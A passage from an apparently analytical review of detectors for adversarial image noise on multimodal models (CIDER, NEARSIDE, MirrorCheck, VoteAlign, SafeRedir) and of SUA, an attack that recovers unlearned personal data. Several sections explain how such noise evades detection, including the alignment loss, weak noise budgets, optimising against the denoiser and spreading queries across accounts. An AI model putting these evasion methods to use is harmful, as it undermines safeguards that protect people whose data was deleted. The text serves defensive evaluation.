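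In the main test, which used 160 new requests, CIDER detected 79.69% of the attacked pairs. Xu and colleagues report 800 pairs, but no whole number out of 800 gives that percentage. It matches 510 out of 640, which would be 160 requests with four images each. Either way, the test used only a handful of attacked images, probably the same ones that helped to set the threshold. It therefore shows that CIDER works on new requests, but gives little evidence about whether it works on new noise. A further test on images from a different attack, ImgJP, gives better evidence about new noise, and CIDER detected 93.87% of those pairs.

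Detection also made the attacks much less successful. Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5 complied with 60% of the harmful requests, and with CIDER it complied with none. Since CIDER missed about 20% of the pairs, LLaVA must have refused those itself. The compliance rate of MiniGPT-4, another open model, fell from 57% to 9%, so it complied with nearly half of the requests that CIDER missed.

The choice of denoiser mattered for LLaVA. When Xu and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a traditional smoothing filter, LLaVA complied with 8.12% of the requests. The other open models' compliance rates changed little.

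### What CIDER costs ordinary users

CIDER added about one second per request, whereas Jailguard, an earlier detector that alters the input several times and compares the model's answers, made processing eight to nine times as long. CIDER's larger drawback is that some ordinary questions are refused. Models protected by it scored about 30% lower overall on MM-Vet, a benchmark of such questions about images. Scores fell most for recognition, general knowledge and language generation, and hardly changed for reading text, spatial reasoning and mathematics.

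A 5% false-alarm rate is too low to explain a loss of this size. Unless CIDER refuses a question, it gives the model the original image, so it can lower a score only by refusing. LLaVA scored 19.1 out of 100 with CIDER. If its loss was typical, it scored about 27 without CIDER and lost about 8 points. Refusing 5% of the questions would lower the score by at most 5 points, and only if LLaVA would have answered all of them perfectly. CIDER must then have refused at least 8% of these harmless questions, or about 30% if it refused easy and hard questions at the same rate.

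This may be because the clean pairs combine harmful requests with random ImageNet photographs. The two have little in common, so denoising the photograph removes nothing relevant to the request. But when someone asks about a dog in a picture, the denoiser may remove details that made the picture similar to the question. The similarity then falls, as it does for an attacked image.

Xu and colleagues also tried giving the models the denoised image whenever CIDER flagged an image, instead of refusing the request. This preserved nearly all of the models' usefulness but made the defence much weaker. For future work, they propose more flexible thresholds for different kinds of content.

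### Later tests

In *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared CIDER with their own detector on three newer models. They used 400 safe questions with images and 400 unsafe ones altered by each of several attacks. They report the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attacked input as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a badly chosen threshold can't explain a low score.

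| Attack | Type | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAJM | Optimised noise | 0.35 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| UMK | Optimised noise | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| HADES | Altered prompt or image content | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| JOOD | Altered prompt or image content | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| MML | Altered prompt or image content | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

CIDER was built on VAJM, the attack by Qi and colleagues, yet it did worse than guessing on VAJM with two of the three models. It did better on JOOD, which is outside its intended scope. When Liang and colleagues took the safe questions from a different benchmark, CIDER's scores for VAJM were even lower, at 0.30, 0.71 and 0.42.

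A detector with no useful signal should score about 0.5, so CIDER's AUROC of 0.13 is strangely low. It ranked the safe input as more suspicious than the attacked one 87% of the time, so reversing its verdicts would have produced a fairly good detector. The MM-Vet result suggests that denoising may lower similarity more for safe inputs than for attacked ones, because the safe questions in this test are about their own images. Liang and colleagues don't examine the cause, and a difference in how they implemented CIDER could also have contributed.

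*Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind SUA, re-tested CIDER on attacks further from its purpose. These were harmful requests written into images as text. CIDER caught 1.0% of them at a false-alarm rate of 5%, fewer than flagging images at random would catch at that rate. These images contain no optimised noise to remove, and Xu and colleagues had warned that CIDER might not work on other kinds of attack. The score also predates a correction to the version of CIDER used by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, so it is weak evidence.

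Evading CIDER is therefore less impressive than CIDER's original results suggest. CIDER is still a natural test for SUA, because SUA's noise is optimised and denoising should reveal the change CIDER looks for.

### Two additions to the attack

The attack objective described so far rewards noise that makes the correct answers likely. Zhang and colleagues added a second term that applies the same loss to denoised photographs, so that the noise still works if a defender denoises the image first. They used DnCNN, a ready-made, general-purpose denoising network, and kept it fixed while optimising the noise.

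The other addition is the alignment loss, which keeps the embeddings of the noisy image and its denoised copy close. In Chen and colleagues' notation it is

1 − cos(E(noisy image), E(denoised copy))

where E stands for the embedding at the projector's output. The grey-box attacker can't see that output, so he uses CLIP's image embeddings instead.

The SUA paper prints the alignment loss as the cosine similarity, inside an objective that the attack minimises. As printed, this would make the two embeddings less similar. But the paper also says that the attack maximises the similarity, and in its results the similarity rises as the alignment loss gets more weight, so the experiment presumably used the right sign.

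The alignment loss has a weight of 0.7, so raising the similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces this part of the objective by only 0.7 × 0.04, or 0.028. If the other terms are averages over the training examples, as Chen and colleagues write them, raising the probability of an answer from 20% to about 20.6% gives the same reduction. The search will therefore match the two images more closely only where doing so reduces recovery very little.

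### Why the question hardly matters

The alignment loss compares two images and leaves out the text, but it still limits CIDER's signal for every possible question. To see why, scale all embeddings to length 1, which doesn't affect their cosine similarities. The signal is then

t · a − t · b = t · (a − b)

Multiplying by t, which has length 1, can't give a result larger than the length of a − b. That length depends only on the similarity of the two images:

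|cos(t, a) − cos(t, b)| ≤ ‖a − b‖ = √(2(1 − cos(a, b)))

If the noisy image and its denoised copy have a similarity of 0.95, no question can produce a signal above 0.32, and at 0.99 the limit is 0.14. An attacker can therefore prepare the noise without knowing what question will accompany it.

These limits are very loose, because the signal reaches them only if the text embedding points exactly along the difference between the two image embeddings. If the text embedding pointed in a random direction in a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with that difference would typically be about 1/64, and the signal would be about 0.005 at a similarity of 0.95 and 0.002 at 0.99. The embeddings of real questions don't point in random directions, and CIDER works only if denoising moves an attacked image away from the text in particular, so the true signal could lie anywhere between these values and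 the limits.

The limits alone can't show that SUA escapes CIDER, because Xu and colleagues define their threshold by its pass rate and don't give its value, which may well be far below 0.14. The calculation shows why the alignment loss should help SUA evade detection. Raising the cosine similarity from 0.95 to 0.99 shrinks the difference between the two embeddings by more than half, and CIDER's signal shrinks with it unless the difference also points more towards the text embedding.

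### How SUA fared

Zhang and colleagues tested both defences on LLaVA-1.5 after unlearning with gradient difference. Their adapted detector, like CIDER, compares how well the image and text match before and after denoising, and it returns "Sorry, I don't know" when it flags an input. The other defence denoises every image before it reaches the model. The table shows the share of blanks the model filled correctly on MLLMU-Bench's forget set.

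| Input | No defence | Detector | Denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 3.67% | 3.67% | 3.00% |
| FigStep | 5.83% | 5.50% | 5.33% |
| Grey-box SUA | 7.83% | 7.33% | 7.16% |
| White-box SUA | 20.67% | 17.67% | 19.83% |

Of 600 blanks, the white-box attack filled 124 without a defence, 106 with the detector and 119 with denoising. Its factuality score fell from 2.05 without a defence to 1.84 with the detector and 1.95 with denoising. In the two published examples, the model still connected the woman with painting and the man with the University of Edinburgh after denoising.

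Denoising hardly helped, but this denoiser was easy to beat because the attacker had optimised the noise against DnCNN, which the defence apparently used too. Denoisers trained to restore late-layer features protected Liao and colleagues' image classifier well, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try one trained on LLaVA's features. Noise optimised without the denoising term might also have withstood DnCNN, but they don't report results for it.

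### How many photographs the detector caught

The accuracy figures give a rough idea of how often the detector flagged an image. A refusal counts as a wrong answer on the fill-in-the-blank questions, and the detector reduced the attack's correct answers from 124 to 106. If it was equally likely to flag photographs with right and wrong answers, it flagged about 15% of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 22%. The 10% fall in factuality suggests a similar rate. The detector therefore caught some of SUA's images but probably missed more than three quarters of them.

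A detector can miss most attacks because its threshold is too lenient. Zhang and colleagues don't give their threshold or its false-alarm rate, but their ablation partly addresses this concern. When they removed the alignment loss, the attack became slightly stronger with no defence in place, but it lost much of its effect against the detector. The detector was therefore strict enough to catch a good deal of SUA's noise when the attacker didn't try to hide it, and the alignment loss allowed more of the noise to get past.

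The ablation is also a little surprising. CIDER is designed to detect noise that brings an image closer to the text, which makes sense for noise that pushes a model towards harmful language. It is not obvious why SUA's noise would bring a portrait closer to "What is her job?". If the adapted detector keeps CIDER's one-sided rule, the noise must often have brought the image closer to the question anyway. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the noise works partly like an extra instruction to follow the question.

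Giving the alignment loss more weight lowered the detection rate and made the noisy images more similar to their denoised copies, but raising the weight above the chosen value of 0.7 brought little further benefit. A larger pixel budget, which allows stronger noise, led to more detections and lower similarity, so SUA depends on weak noise to avoid detection. The alignment loss still helped at every budget tested.

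### How stealthy is "stealthy"?

Zhang and colleagues say that the alignment loss keeps the attack "semantically unnoticeable". Their experiments support the narrower claim that it makes the noise harder to catch for detectors that use a denoised copy. The alignment loss never compares the noisy photograph with the clean one, so the embeddings of the noisy photograph and its denoised copy can be almost identical while both are far from the clean photograph's embedding.

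A high similarity between a noisy image and its denoised copy can mean either that the noise barely affects the embedding or that the denoiser removed little of the noise. If the denoiser did nothing, for example, the two images would be identical and their similarity would be exactly 1, however far the noise had moved the embedding.

For SUA, the second explanation must be at least partly right. The model recovers nearly as many answers from denoised images as from noisy ones, and its answers can change only if the embeddings do. So the denoised copy's embedding must also differ from the clean photograph's in a way that changes the model's answers. This undermines CIDER, which uses the denoised copy as a stand-in for the clean original, because the attack's effect survives denoising.

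Zhang and colleagues had the clean photographs, so they could have reported the similarity between each one and its noisy version. That would have shown whether the noise is hard to notice or only hard for this denoiser to remove. If it is only hard to remove, detectors that compare an input with known clean images might still find it.

It would also help to know how similar clean photographs are to their own denoised copies, since denoising changes every image a little. If the similarity were usually about 0.97 for clean portraits and SUA's noise raised it to 0.99, denoising would change the noisy portraits less than expected, and a detector that flags unusual values in either direction could catch them.

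Changing the denoiser is another simple countermeasure that remains untested. CIDER uses a diffusion model and checks copies denoised at several strengths, whereas the SUA paper names only DnCNN. The alignment loss covers only the copy that DnCNN produces, so it does not bound the signal from a different denoiser. An attacker who learned of the change could optimise against the new denoiser, or against several at once, but matching more copies would leave less freedom to recover answers.

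The missing false-alarm rate matters most when someone attacks many photographs. If the detector flags 15% of SUA's images, independently of one another, an attacker who submits ten has an 80% chance of setting off at least one alarm. But if it also flags 5% of ordinary photographs, an innocent user who submits ten has a 40% chance of doing the same, so the operator can't treat one alarm as proof of an attack.

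The detector may have a low false-alarm rate on clean photographs, since the unlearned model filled in 22 blanks both with and without it. Twenty-two answers are too few to be sure, because a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of photographs would still leave all 22 answers unblocked about one time in ten. The factuality score for clean photographs also stayed at 0.56, but these scores evidently vary somewhat between runs. With the detector, the score for photographs with random noise rose from 0.58 to 0.64, and blocking answers should not raise it.

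## Other ways to detect manipulated inputs from their embeddings

CIDER depends on a denoised copy, and SUA's noise survives denoising. Several other detectors work without denoising, but there seem to be no published tests of them on image noise that recovers unlearned content. Zhang and colleagues tested SUA only against their adapted CIDER. The other detectors' detection rates come from jailbreaks, misclassified photographs and image generators, so they apply to SUA only if its noise leaves similar traces.

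### One direction for all attacks

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced a detector called NEARSIDE in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*. It reads one embedding from the language model's last layer, at the final position of the input, after the model has processed the image and the question and just before it chooses the first word of its answer.

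Huang and colleagues collected pairs of inputs with the same request, one with a clean photograph and one with jailbreak noise added. They subtracted the clean embedding from the attacked one in each pair and averaged the differences to get a single direction, D. The score of a new input with embedding E is

(E · D) / ‖D‖

which measures how far the embedding extends in that direction. The threshold is halfway between the average scores of the clean and the attacked training inputs.

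Huang and colleagues trained and tested the detector separately on LLaVA and MiniGPT-4. Each model had 500 training pairs and three test sets of 500 pairs, with noise of up to 32/255. They kept only pairs in which the noise had turned a harmless answer into a harmful one. They report precision and recall, which also give the false-alarm rate because each test set has equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs.

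| Test set | LLaVA, detected | LLaVA, false alarms | MiniGPT-4, detected | MiniGPT-4, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (harmful requests) | 78.2% | 9.4% | 99.6% | 0.8% |
| D-corpus (derogatory sentences) | 88.4% | 0.4% | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| Harm-Data (harmful requests) | 43.0% | 1.0% | 100% | 0% |

The threshold fits some test sets badly. On Harm-Data, a lower threshold would have raised LLaVA's detection rate from 43.0% to 87.6%, with false alarms at about 7%. But Huang and colleagues found that threshold by looking at the test results, which a defender facing a new attack couldn't do.

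Weaker noise was harder to detect. In a smaller test on LLaVA with 100 attacked images per setting, the detector caught 98% when the noise had no limit, 89% at a limit of 64/255 and 70% at 16/255, which is still above SUA's limit of 12/255.

The direction also transferred poorly from MiniGPT-4 to LLaVA, even after a linear conversion between the two models' embeddings. On HH-RLHF, it flagged 77.6% of the attacked inputs but also 49% of the clean ones.

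For SUA, a defender could compute the direction from photographs of forgotten people with and without recovery noise. But the last layer's embedding directly determines the first word of the answer, so the detector may partly measure what the model is about to write. With recovery noise, an unlearned model starts an ordinary sentence about a forgotten person, much as it does for a retained person without noise, so the detector might also flag ordinary questions about retained people.

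### Distance from ordinary photographs

Detectors such as GeoDetect, by Hasanebrahimi and colleagues, rely on attacked embeddings lying unusually far from clean ones. A common way to measure this is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account that clean embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. With m for the average clean embedding and Σ for the matrix that records how clean embeddings vary, the squared distance of an embedding s is

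(s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m)

This amounts to measuring the deviation along each main direction in standard deviations, squaring the results and adding them up.

The sum makes the test sensitive to some shifts and almost insensitive to others. If clean embeddings with 4,096 numbers follow a normal distribution, their squared distances average 4,096 and vary by about 90. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations along one main direction adds only 0.09 on average, which is far too little to detect. The same shift along every main direction adds 369, about four times the ordinary variation. A small shift can also stand out in a direction in which clean photographs hardly vary, since it might amount to 30 standard deviations there and add 900.

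Estimating Σ for 4,096 numbers takes well over 4,096 clean photographs. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses a smaller description of the image. The method compares the image's CLIP embedding with a fixed set of general text prompts in seven categories and computes the distance within the two categories that match best. A small trained network then classifies the image using this distance and other measurements, such as how much the similarities change when the image is slightly altered. The attacks in the experiments made CLIP misclassify images. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report that the detector did better than the embedding-distance methods they compared it with and kept much of its performance on attacks it wasn't trained on.

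*VoteAlign* (Wan and Yang, 2026) also trains a detector on clean and attacked images, and focuses on keeping false alarms extremely rare. The detector uses CLIP's internal embeddings after the fourth, eighth and last of its twelve blocks of layers. It averages the scores that three small functions give the input. Two of these functions give extra weight to the clean images that look most like attacks. The detector raises an alarm only if the average exceeds a threshold and a separately trained linear classifier also flags the input.

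Wan and Yang set the detector's threshold using 50,000 clean images. They made it slightly stricter than those images alone would require, so that sampling error would be unlikely to leave the true false-alarm rate above the target. They then tested the detector on another 100,000 clean images and on attacked versions of 5,000 more, counting only attacks that made CLIP choose a wrong label. The detector caught 99.97% of these attacks and flagged 27 clean images. The best competing detector caught 95.56% and flagged 89.

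These results are striking because the noise was limited to 3/255, a quarter of SUA's budget. However, the attacks used projected gradient descent, which also produced the training examples, and were not designed to avoid the detector. They were also designed to make CLIP misclassify objects, whereas SUA works only if the face remains recognisable, so it may disturb CLIP's embeddings less or in a different way.

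### Drawing the model's answer

MirrorCheck, by Fares, Ziu and colleagues (2024), tests whether the model's output matches the input image. The model describes the image, an image generator draws a new one from that description, and an image encoder turns both images into embeddings. If noise has made the model describe a dog as a cat, the generator draws a cat, and the low cosine similarity between the two embeddings indicates an attack. To make evasion harder, a second version picks the generator and encoders at random and slightly alters the encoders' parameters each time.

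Fares and colleagues used 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images in each experiment, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table gives the share of images that each detector classified correctly, for five of the models they tested.

| Model | MirrorCheck | Randomised MirrorCheck | CIDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 96% | 95% | 84% |
| BLIP-2 | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| LLaVA | 82% | 85% | 83% |
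| OpenFlamingo | 81% | 81% | 84% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 66% | 67% | 85% |

With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, 85% accuracy means that the detection rate is 70 points above the false-alarm rate. The detector could, for example, catch 85% of attacks with 15% false alarms, or 75% with 5%. For MiniGPT-4, the two rates are only 34 points apart. Fares and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes this difference. Their choice treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which suits a test where half the images are attacks better than a service where attacks are rare.

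The randomised version was also tested on UniDiffuser against an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence. With seven or more encoders, the defence classified over 98% of the images correctly. Against an ordinary attack on the same model, seven encoders gave 91% to 92%. An attack that tries to evade a detector should be harder to catch, so this one was probably weak. The test also used only ten image-target pairs. The whole check takes about 15 seconds per image, or 1.2 seconds if the generator uses fewer steps.

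MirrorCheck seems a poor match for recovery noise in any case. It catches noise that makes the model misdescribe the picture, whereas SUA makes the model give true answers. Given a woman's portrait with SUA's noise, the model would probably still describe a woman. Generating an image from the model's answer wouldn't help, because an image of "New York City" looks nothing like a portrait of a man who lives there, even when the portrait is clean.

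### Watching the prompt in image generators

In *SafeRedir*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a detector of the same name on attempts to recover unlearned content, but in text-to-image models. They used Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model in which the embedding of the user's prompt guides each denoising step. The detector runs alongside the model and takes the prompt embedding, the unfinished image and the step number as input. When it detects unwanted content, such as nudity, it shifts the embeddings of the relevant words towards a harmless version of the prompt. The model's parameters don't change.

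The detector was trained on 600 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. The table shows detection rates for two sets of prompts for nude images, some explicit and others disguised to get past filters. "Per step" is the detection rate averaged over all the steps, and "any step" is the share of prompts the detector flags at least once.

| What the detector reads | Explicit, per step | Explicit, any step | Disguised, per step | Disguised, any step |
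|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt embedding | 89.17% | 97.20% | 51.68% | 93.50% |
| Unfinished image | 66.98% | 93.76% | 42.37% | 90.12% |
| Both, with step number | 99.73% | 99.98% | 74.72% | 99.60% |

SafeRedir acts as soon as one step triggers it, so the any-step figures describe how it works in practice. But checking at every step also creates more chances for a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged a harmless prompt 1% of the time at each of 50 independent steps, it would flag 39% of harmless prompts at least once. The steps are not independent, so the true share would be smaller. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but the pictures for harmless prompts were about as good as those from competing methods, which suggests that serious interference was uncommon.

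An ordinary attack on the prompt against SafeRedir brought back nudity in 9.38% of cases, churches in 3.12% and the style of Van Gogh in 50.16%. Liu, Chen and colleagues then tried several versions of an adaptive attack on the nudity task. These succeeded in 1.56% to 7.81% of cases, so even the best version succeeded less often than the ordinary attack. An attacker who knows about the detector can always use the ordinary attack instead, so the adaptive one may not have been strong enough to test how well SafeRedir resists such an attacker.

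Adding SafeRedir to ten generators that had already undergone unlearning also lowered the attack's success rate on nudity, by 44 percentage points on average. For one called ConceptPrune, the rate fell from 100% to 17%.

A similar detector for SUA would need a description of the unlearned content. A developer can describe a general category like nudity without keeping anyone's data. But to recognise questions about particular people the model was made to forget, the detector would need some record of their faces, which is awkward to keep after they have asked for deletion.

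### The same pattern in many photographs

Universal noise repeats the same pattern, so averaging the embeddings of many photographs can reveal a shift that is too small to detect in one. Suppose SUA's noise shifts every embedding by 0.3 standard deviations of the variation between clean photographs. A threshold that flags 5% of clean photographs would catch only 8.9% of noisy ones. The standard deviation of an average of 100 independent photographs, called the standard error, is a tenth as large, so the same shift equals 3 standard errors. A threshold that flags 5% of clean averages would then catch 91% of the averages of noisy photographs.

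An attacker can make the noise harder to detect by mixing in ordinary photographs. If only 10 of the 100 photographs carry the noise, the average moves by 0.03 standard deviations, and the defender would need 10,000 photographs with the same proportion of noisy ones for that shift to equal 3 standard errors again.

The calculation also assumes that the defender knows which direction to examine. A defender who tested all 4,096 main directions would find about 11 with deviations of more than 3 standard errors by chance. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% would require a threshold of about 4.4 standard errors. Even if the shift lay exactly along one of those directions, the defender would need about 210 noisy photographs for a 50% chance of detecting it.

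A bigger problem in practice is that one person's photographs may not be independent, because they tend to share a camera, a compression setting and often a subject. A set of 100 unmanipulated passport photographs may differ from the average user's uploads by far more than 0.3 standard deviations. The defender would need to compare them with clean photographs of the same sort.

Once the defender knows the pattern, one photograph may be enough, without any embeddings. The defender can multiply the photograph by the pattern, value by value, and add up the results. If SUA's noise uses its full budget everywhere, its total length is

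√338,688 × 12/255 ≈ 27

on the scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. If colour values varied independently by 0.25 each, clean photographs would vary by only 0.25 along the pattern, so the noise would stand out by about 110 standard deviations. Real photographs may vary much more along it, but there is a lot of room to spare. The defender could estimate the pattern by averaging attacked photographs. With 100 of them, the typical error would be 0.025 per colour value, compared with noise of 0.047.

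This works like a virus scanner that searches for known malicious code, so an attacker can get round it by changing the pattern. Someone with the model's parameters can do that easily, since Zhang and colleagues could make an effective pattern from a single photograph. A detector that recognises universal noise in general would be more useful. In 2018, Akhtar, Liu and Mian built one for image classifiers. One network is designed to remove the noise from an image, and a separate classifier predicts from the removed part whether there was an attack. They trained the detector on many patterns so that it could recognise new ones.

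An attacker using the grey-box version of SUA may have to submit thousands of slightly different copies of the same photograph while making the noise. In 2019, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed recording each user's recent queries and flagging users who send too many near-copies. This could expose him unless he spreads the queries over many accounts. It would miss an attacker who makes the noise on his own copy of the model and submits each finished photograph once.

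### When one image in 10,000 is an attack

Laboratory tests usually contain as many attacked images as clean ones, whereas nearly all images on a real service are clean. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 is an attack and that a detector catches 50% of attacks with a 5% false-alarm rate. In a million images, it would catch 50 of the 100 attacks but also flag about 50,000 clean images, so only about 0.1% of its alarms would be correct.

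The table repeats the calculation with some of the published rates, on the assumption that each detector would do as well on the service's images as it did in its own test.

| Detector and test | Detected | False-alarm rate | False alarms per million images | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 50% | 5% | 49,995 | 0.1% |
| NEARSIDE, LLaVA, HH-RLHF | 78.2% | 9.4% | about 94,000 | 0.08% |
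| NEARSIDE, LLaVA, D-corpus | 88.4% | 0.4% | about 4,000 | 2% |
| VoteAlign | 99.97% | 0.027% | 270 | 27% |

Even with VoteAlign, nearly three quarters of the alarms would be false. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one ten-thousandth of the detection rate. The detector that catches 50% of attacks would then have to flag no more than about 1 in 20,000 clean images.

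A small test can't establish a rate that low. NEARSIDE raised no false alarms on MiniGPT-4's 500 clean Harm-Data inputs, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. The size of Wan and Yang's test, 100,000 clean images, therefore matters as much as their low count of false alarms.

The harm from false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. If an alarm only makes the model reply "Sorry, I don't know", the detector with a 5% false-alarm rate leaves one clean request in twenty unanswered. Some operators might accept that to protect people who had their data deleted.

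An operator could count an account's alarms before suspending it, since many alarms are much stronger evidence than one. The same detector would raise about 50 alarms from 100 attacked photographs, compared with 5 from 100 clean ones. If the alarms were independent, suspending accounts after 20 alarms would catch almost every attacker who sent 100 photographs, and fewer than one in a million innocent users who sent as many. But one user's photographs resemble each other, so false alarms would cluster and the threshold would need to be higher.

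### Why strong detection claims deserve suspicion

Many early detectors did well against ordinary attacks but failed against adaptive ones. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect this, even though detecting an attack seems easier than answering correctly despite it, since the detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

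An image classifier with a detector attached can either label an image or reject it. The combination is robust for a photograph if it labels the clean version correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within some distance ε. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a robust system could turn it into a classifier that never rejects and still resists changes of up to ε/2.

To label an altered photograph that is within ε/2 of the clean one, the new classifier first runs the original system and uses its label if it gives one. Otherwise, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of the altered photograph for one that the system accepts, and uses that image's label. At least one such image exists, because the clean photograph qualifies. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean photograph, and within that distance the system gives only correct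 labels or rejections, so the label must be correct.

The same argument explains why a code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct about half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust to changes of ε/2 yields a detector robust to changes of ε, though the detector may be less accurate on clean images.

This gives a quick check on published claims. A detector that Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2017 appeared to protect at least 76% of ImageNet photographs against changes of up to 10/255. If that were true for every possible attack, it would imply a classifier with 76% accuracy under changes of up to 5/255. The best classifier available to Tramèr reached 30%. He found that 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied classifiers far better than any known at the time. He thinks this is mainly because most of the papers tested fixed attacks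 and treated the results as if they covered all attacks.

A practical detector could exist even if no practical classifier matched it, because the proof's search through all nearby images would take far too long to run. Tramèr doubts that this possibility matters much, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack training data more than computing power, and his construction needs no extra data. The result also concerns the worst case, so a detector could still stop attackers who don't know about it. Finally, the proof requires a proper measure of distance between images, which a pixel budget provides but the size of a sticker on a photograph does not.

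The proof covers classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels, so it applies only loosely to a multimodal language model that writes free text. But a detector may have even less of an advantage for forgotten people than in Tramèr's setting, because its refusal and the unlearned model's proper response to a photograph of a forgotten person can be the same sentence, "Sorry, I don't know". To be secure against adaptive attacks, the model and detector together would have to give that response to such photographs under every noise pattern within the full budget, while still answering questions about everyone else.

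## Unlearning methods built to resist recovery

Input screening would be unnecessary if no noise pattern could make a model reveal private answers. Several groups have tried to make unlearning harder to undo by changing how they train the model. Most of them aimed to resist later fine-tuning rather than noise, so their results bear on SUA only indirectly.

### Forgetting the face but keeping the facts

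*Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a multimodal model answers a question about a pictured person in two steps. The image encoder and projector recognise the face, then the language model retrieves what it has stored about that person. The method freezes the language model and retrains only the visual part. Afterwards the model should fail to answer "Where does he live?" from a man's photograph, but still answer when the question gives his name.

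This goal is narrower than that of most deletion requests. The man's address stays in the model on purpose, and anyone who learns his name can ask for it in text. Wang and colleagues suggest a second round of text unlearning for cases where the facts should also be removed.

Ordinary unlearning objectives score only the final answer, so the training signal has to travel back through the whole frozen language model before it reaches the visual part. Wang and colleagues argue that it arrives too weak, and add a signal at the projector's output. For each photograph of a retained person, they take the embeddings f from the model in training and t from the original model, and add

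β · ‖f − t‖²

to the loss, with β set to 0.3. Distillation is the usual name for training one model to imitate another, hence "visual knowledge distillation". This term protects the retained people and leaves out the forgotten ones. The forgetting still comes from a term that makes the correct answers unlikely, as in gradient difference. Before training, the method also removes neurons that respond mainly to the forgotten photographs, and it lets the forgetting term change only those parameters that matter more for these photographs than for everything else.

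The table shows multiple-choice accuracy for LLaVA-1.5 on MLLMU-Bench. MMUnlearner also restricts which parameters unlearning can change, but it trains the language model as well.

| Model | Forgotten people, photograph | Forgotten people, text only | Retained people, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 45.8% | 38.4% | 45.2% |
| Gradient difference | 40.0% | 33.6% | 44.3% |
| MMUnlearner | 31.2% | 34.2% | 44.2% |
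| Visual knowledge distillation | 29.8% | 35.8% | 45.0% |
| Visual part only, no distillation or parameter selection | 15.8% | 24.0% | 20.5% |

Retraining the visual part without the two safeguards ruined the model's answers about everyone. With both safeguards, the model kept nearly all its accuracy on retained people, but it beat MMUnlearner by only about a point in each column.

Text-only accuracy fell slightly with the full method and by 14 points in the last row, which is puzzling because a frozen language model that receives no image should answer exactly as before. Perhaps the text questions came with a blank image, which the altered visual part processed.

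Wang and colleagues tested whether the forgetting would last by fine-tuning the unlearned models for five passes on 20% of the forgotten photographs and their questions. Accuracy on the forgotten people's photographs rose from 29.3% to 30.6% with their method and from 29.1% to 37.4% with MMUnlearner. With MANU, which removes neurons without fine-tuning, it rose from 38.6% to 42.9%.

The new method's rise of 1.3 points is small, but the comparison with MMUnlearner may not be fair. Relearning also raised text-only accuracy by nearly 10 points for MMUnlearner and by less than one for the new method. This difference would be expected if the language model was frozen during relearning only for the new method, and a real attacker has no reason to freeze it. The experiment also lacks a retain-only model, so some of MMUnlearner's 8-point rise may be new learning rather than recovered memory.

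Wang and colleagues did not test image noise, and their method looks vulnerable to it because the frozen language model still gives the original answer whenever it receives the original embeddings. Noise that restored the projector's original output for the man's photograph would also bring back his address. A single noise pattern might do this for many people if unlearning had shifted the embeddings of all the forgotten faces in a similar direction. Otherwise, an attacker would probably need separate noise for each photograph.

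### Training against the worst disturbance

Adversarial training prepares a model for attacks by including them in its training. *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to unlearning in text-only models. In each round, an inner step searches for a perturbation that revives the forgotten answer, and an outer step updates the model's parameters so that the answer stays unlikely despite the perturbation.

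Searching through possible wordings of a question is slow, so they disturb the model's internal state directly. They add a list of numbers, δ, to the state at one layer and limit its length to κ. With θ for the model's parameters, the objective is

max over θ of E[ min over δ of −log p(y | x, δ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ κ

where E averages over the forget set. The inner minimum makes the forgotten answer y as likely as a disturbance of that size can make it, and the outer maximum pushes it down again.

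Suppose an unlearned model gives a forgotten answer a probability of one in a million, but the worst disturbance raises it to 10%. Ordinary unlearning has little left to do because it uses the loss without the disturbance, which is already 13.8, while adversarial training uses the loss under the disturbance, which is only 2.3, and must still lower the answer's probability considerably.

Yuan and colleagues combined this with gradient ascent and NPO. They tested the results on RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge such as facts about J. K. Rowling. The scores below, out of 100, measure how much of the correct answer LLaMA-3-8B's reply contains. "Related facts" are neighbouring facts that the model should keep.

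| Method | Facts to forget | Related facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| Gradient ascent, adversarial | 57.2 | 74.0 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO, adversarial | 15.5 | 63.3 |

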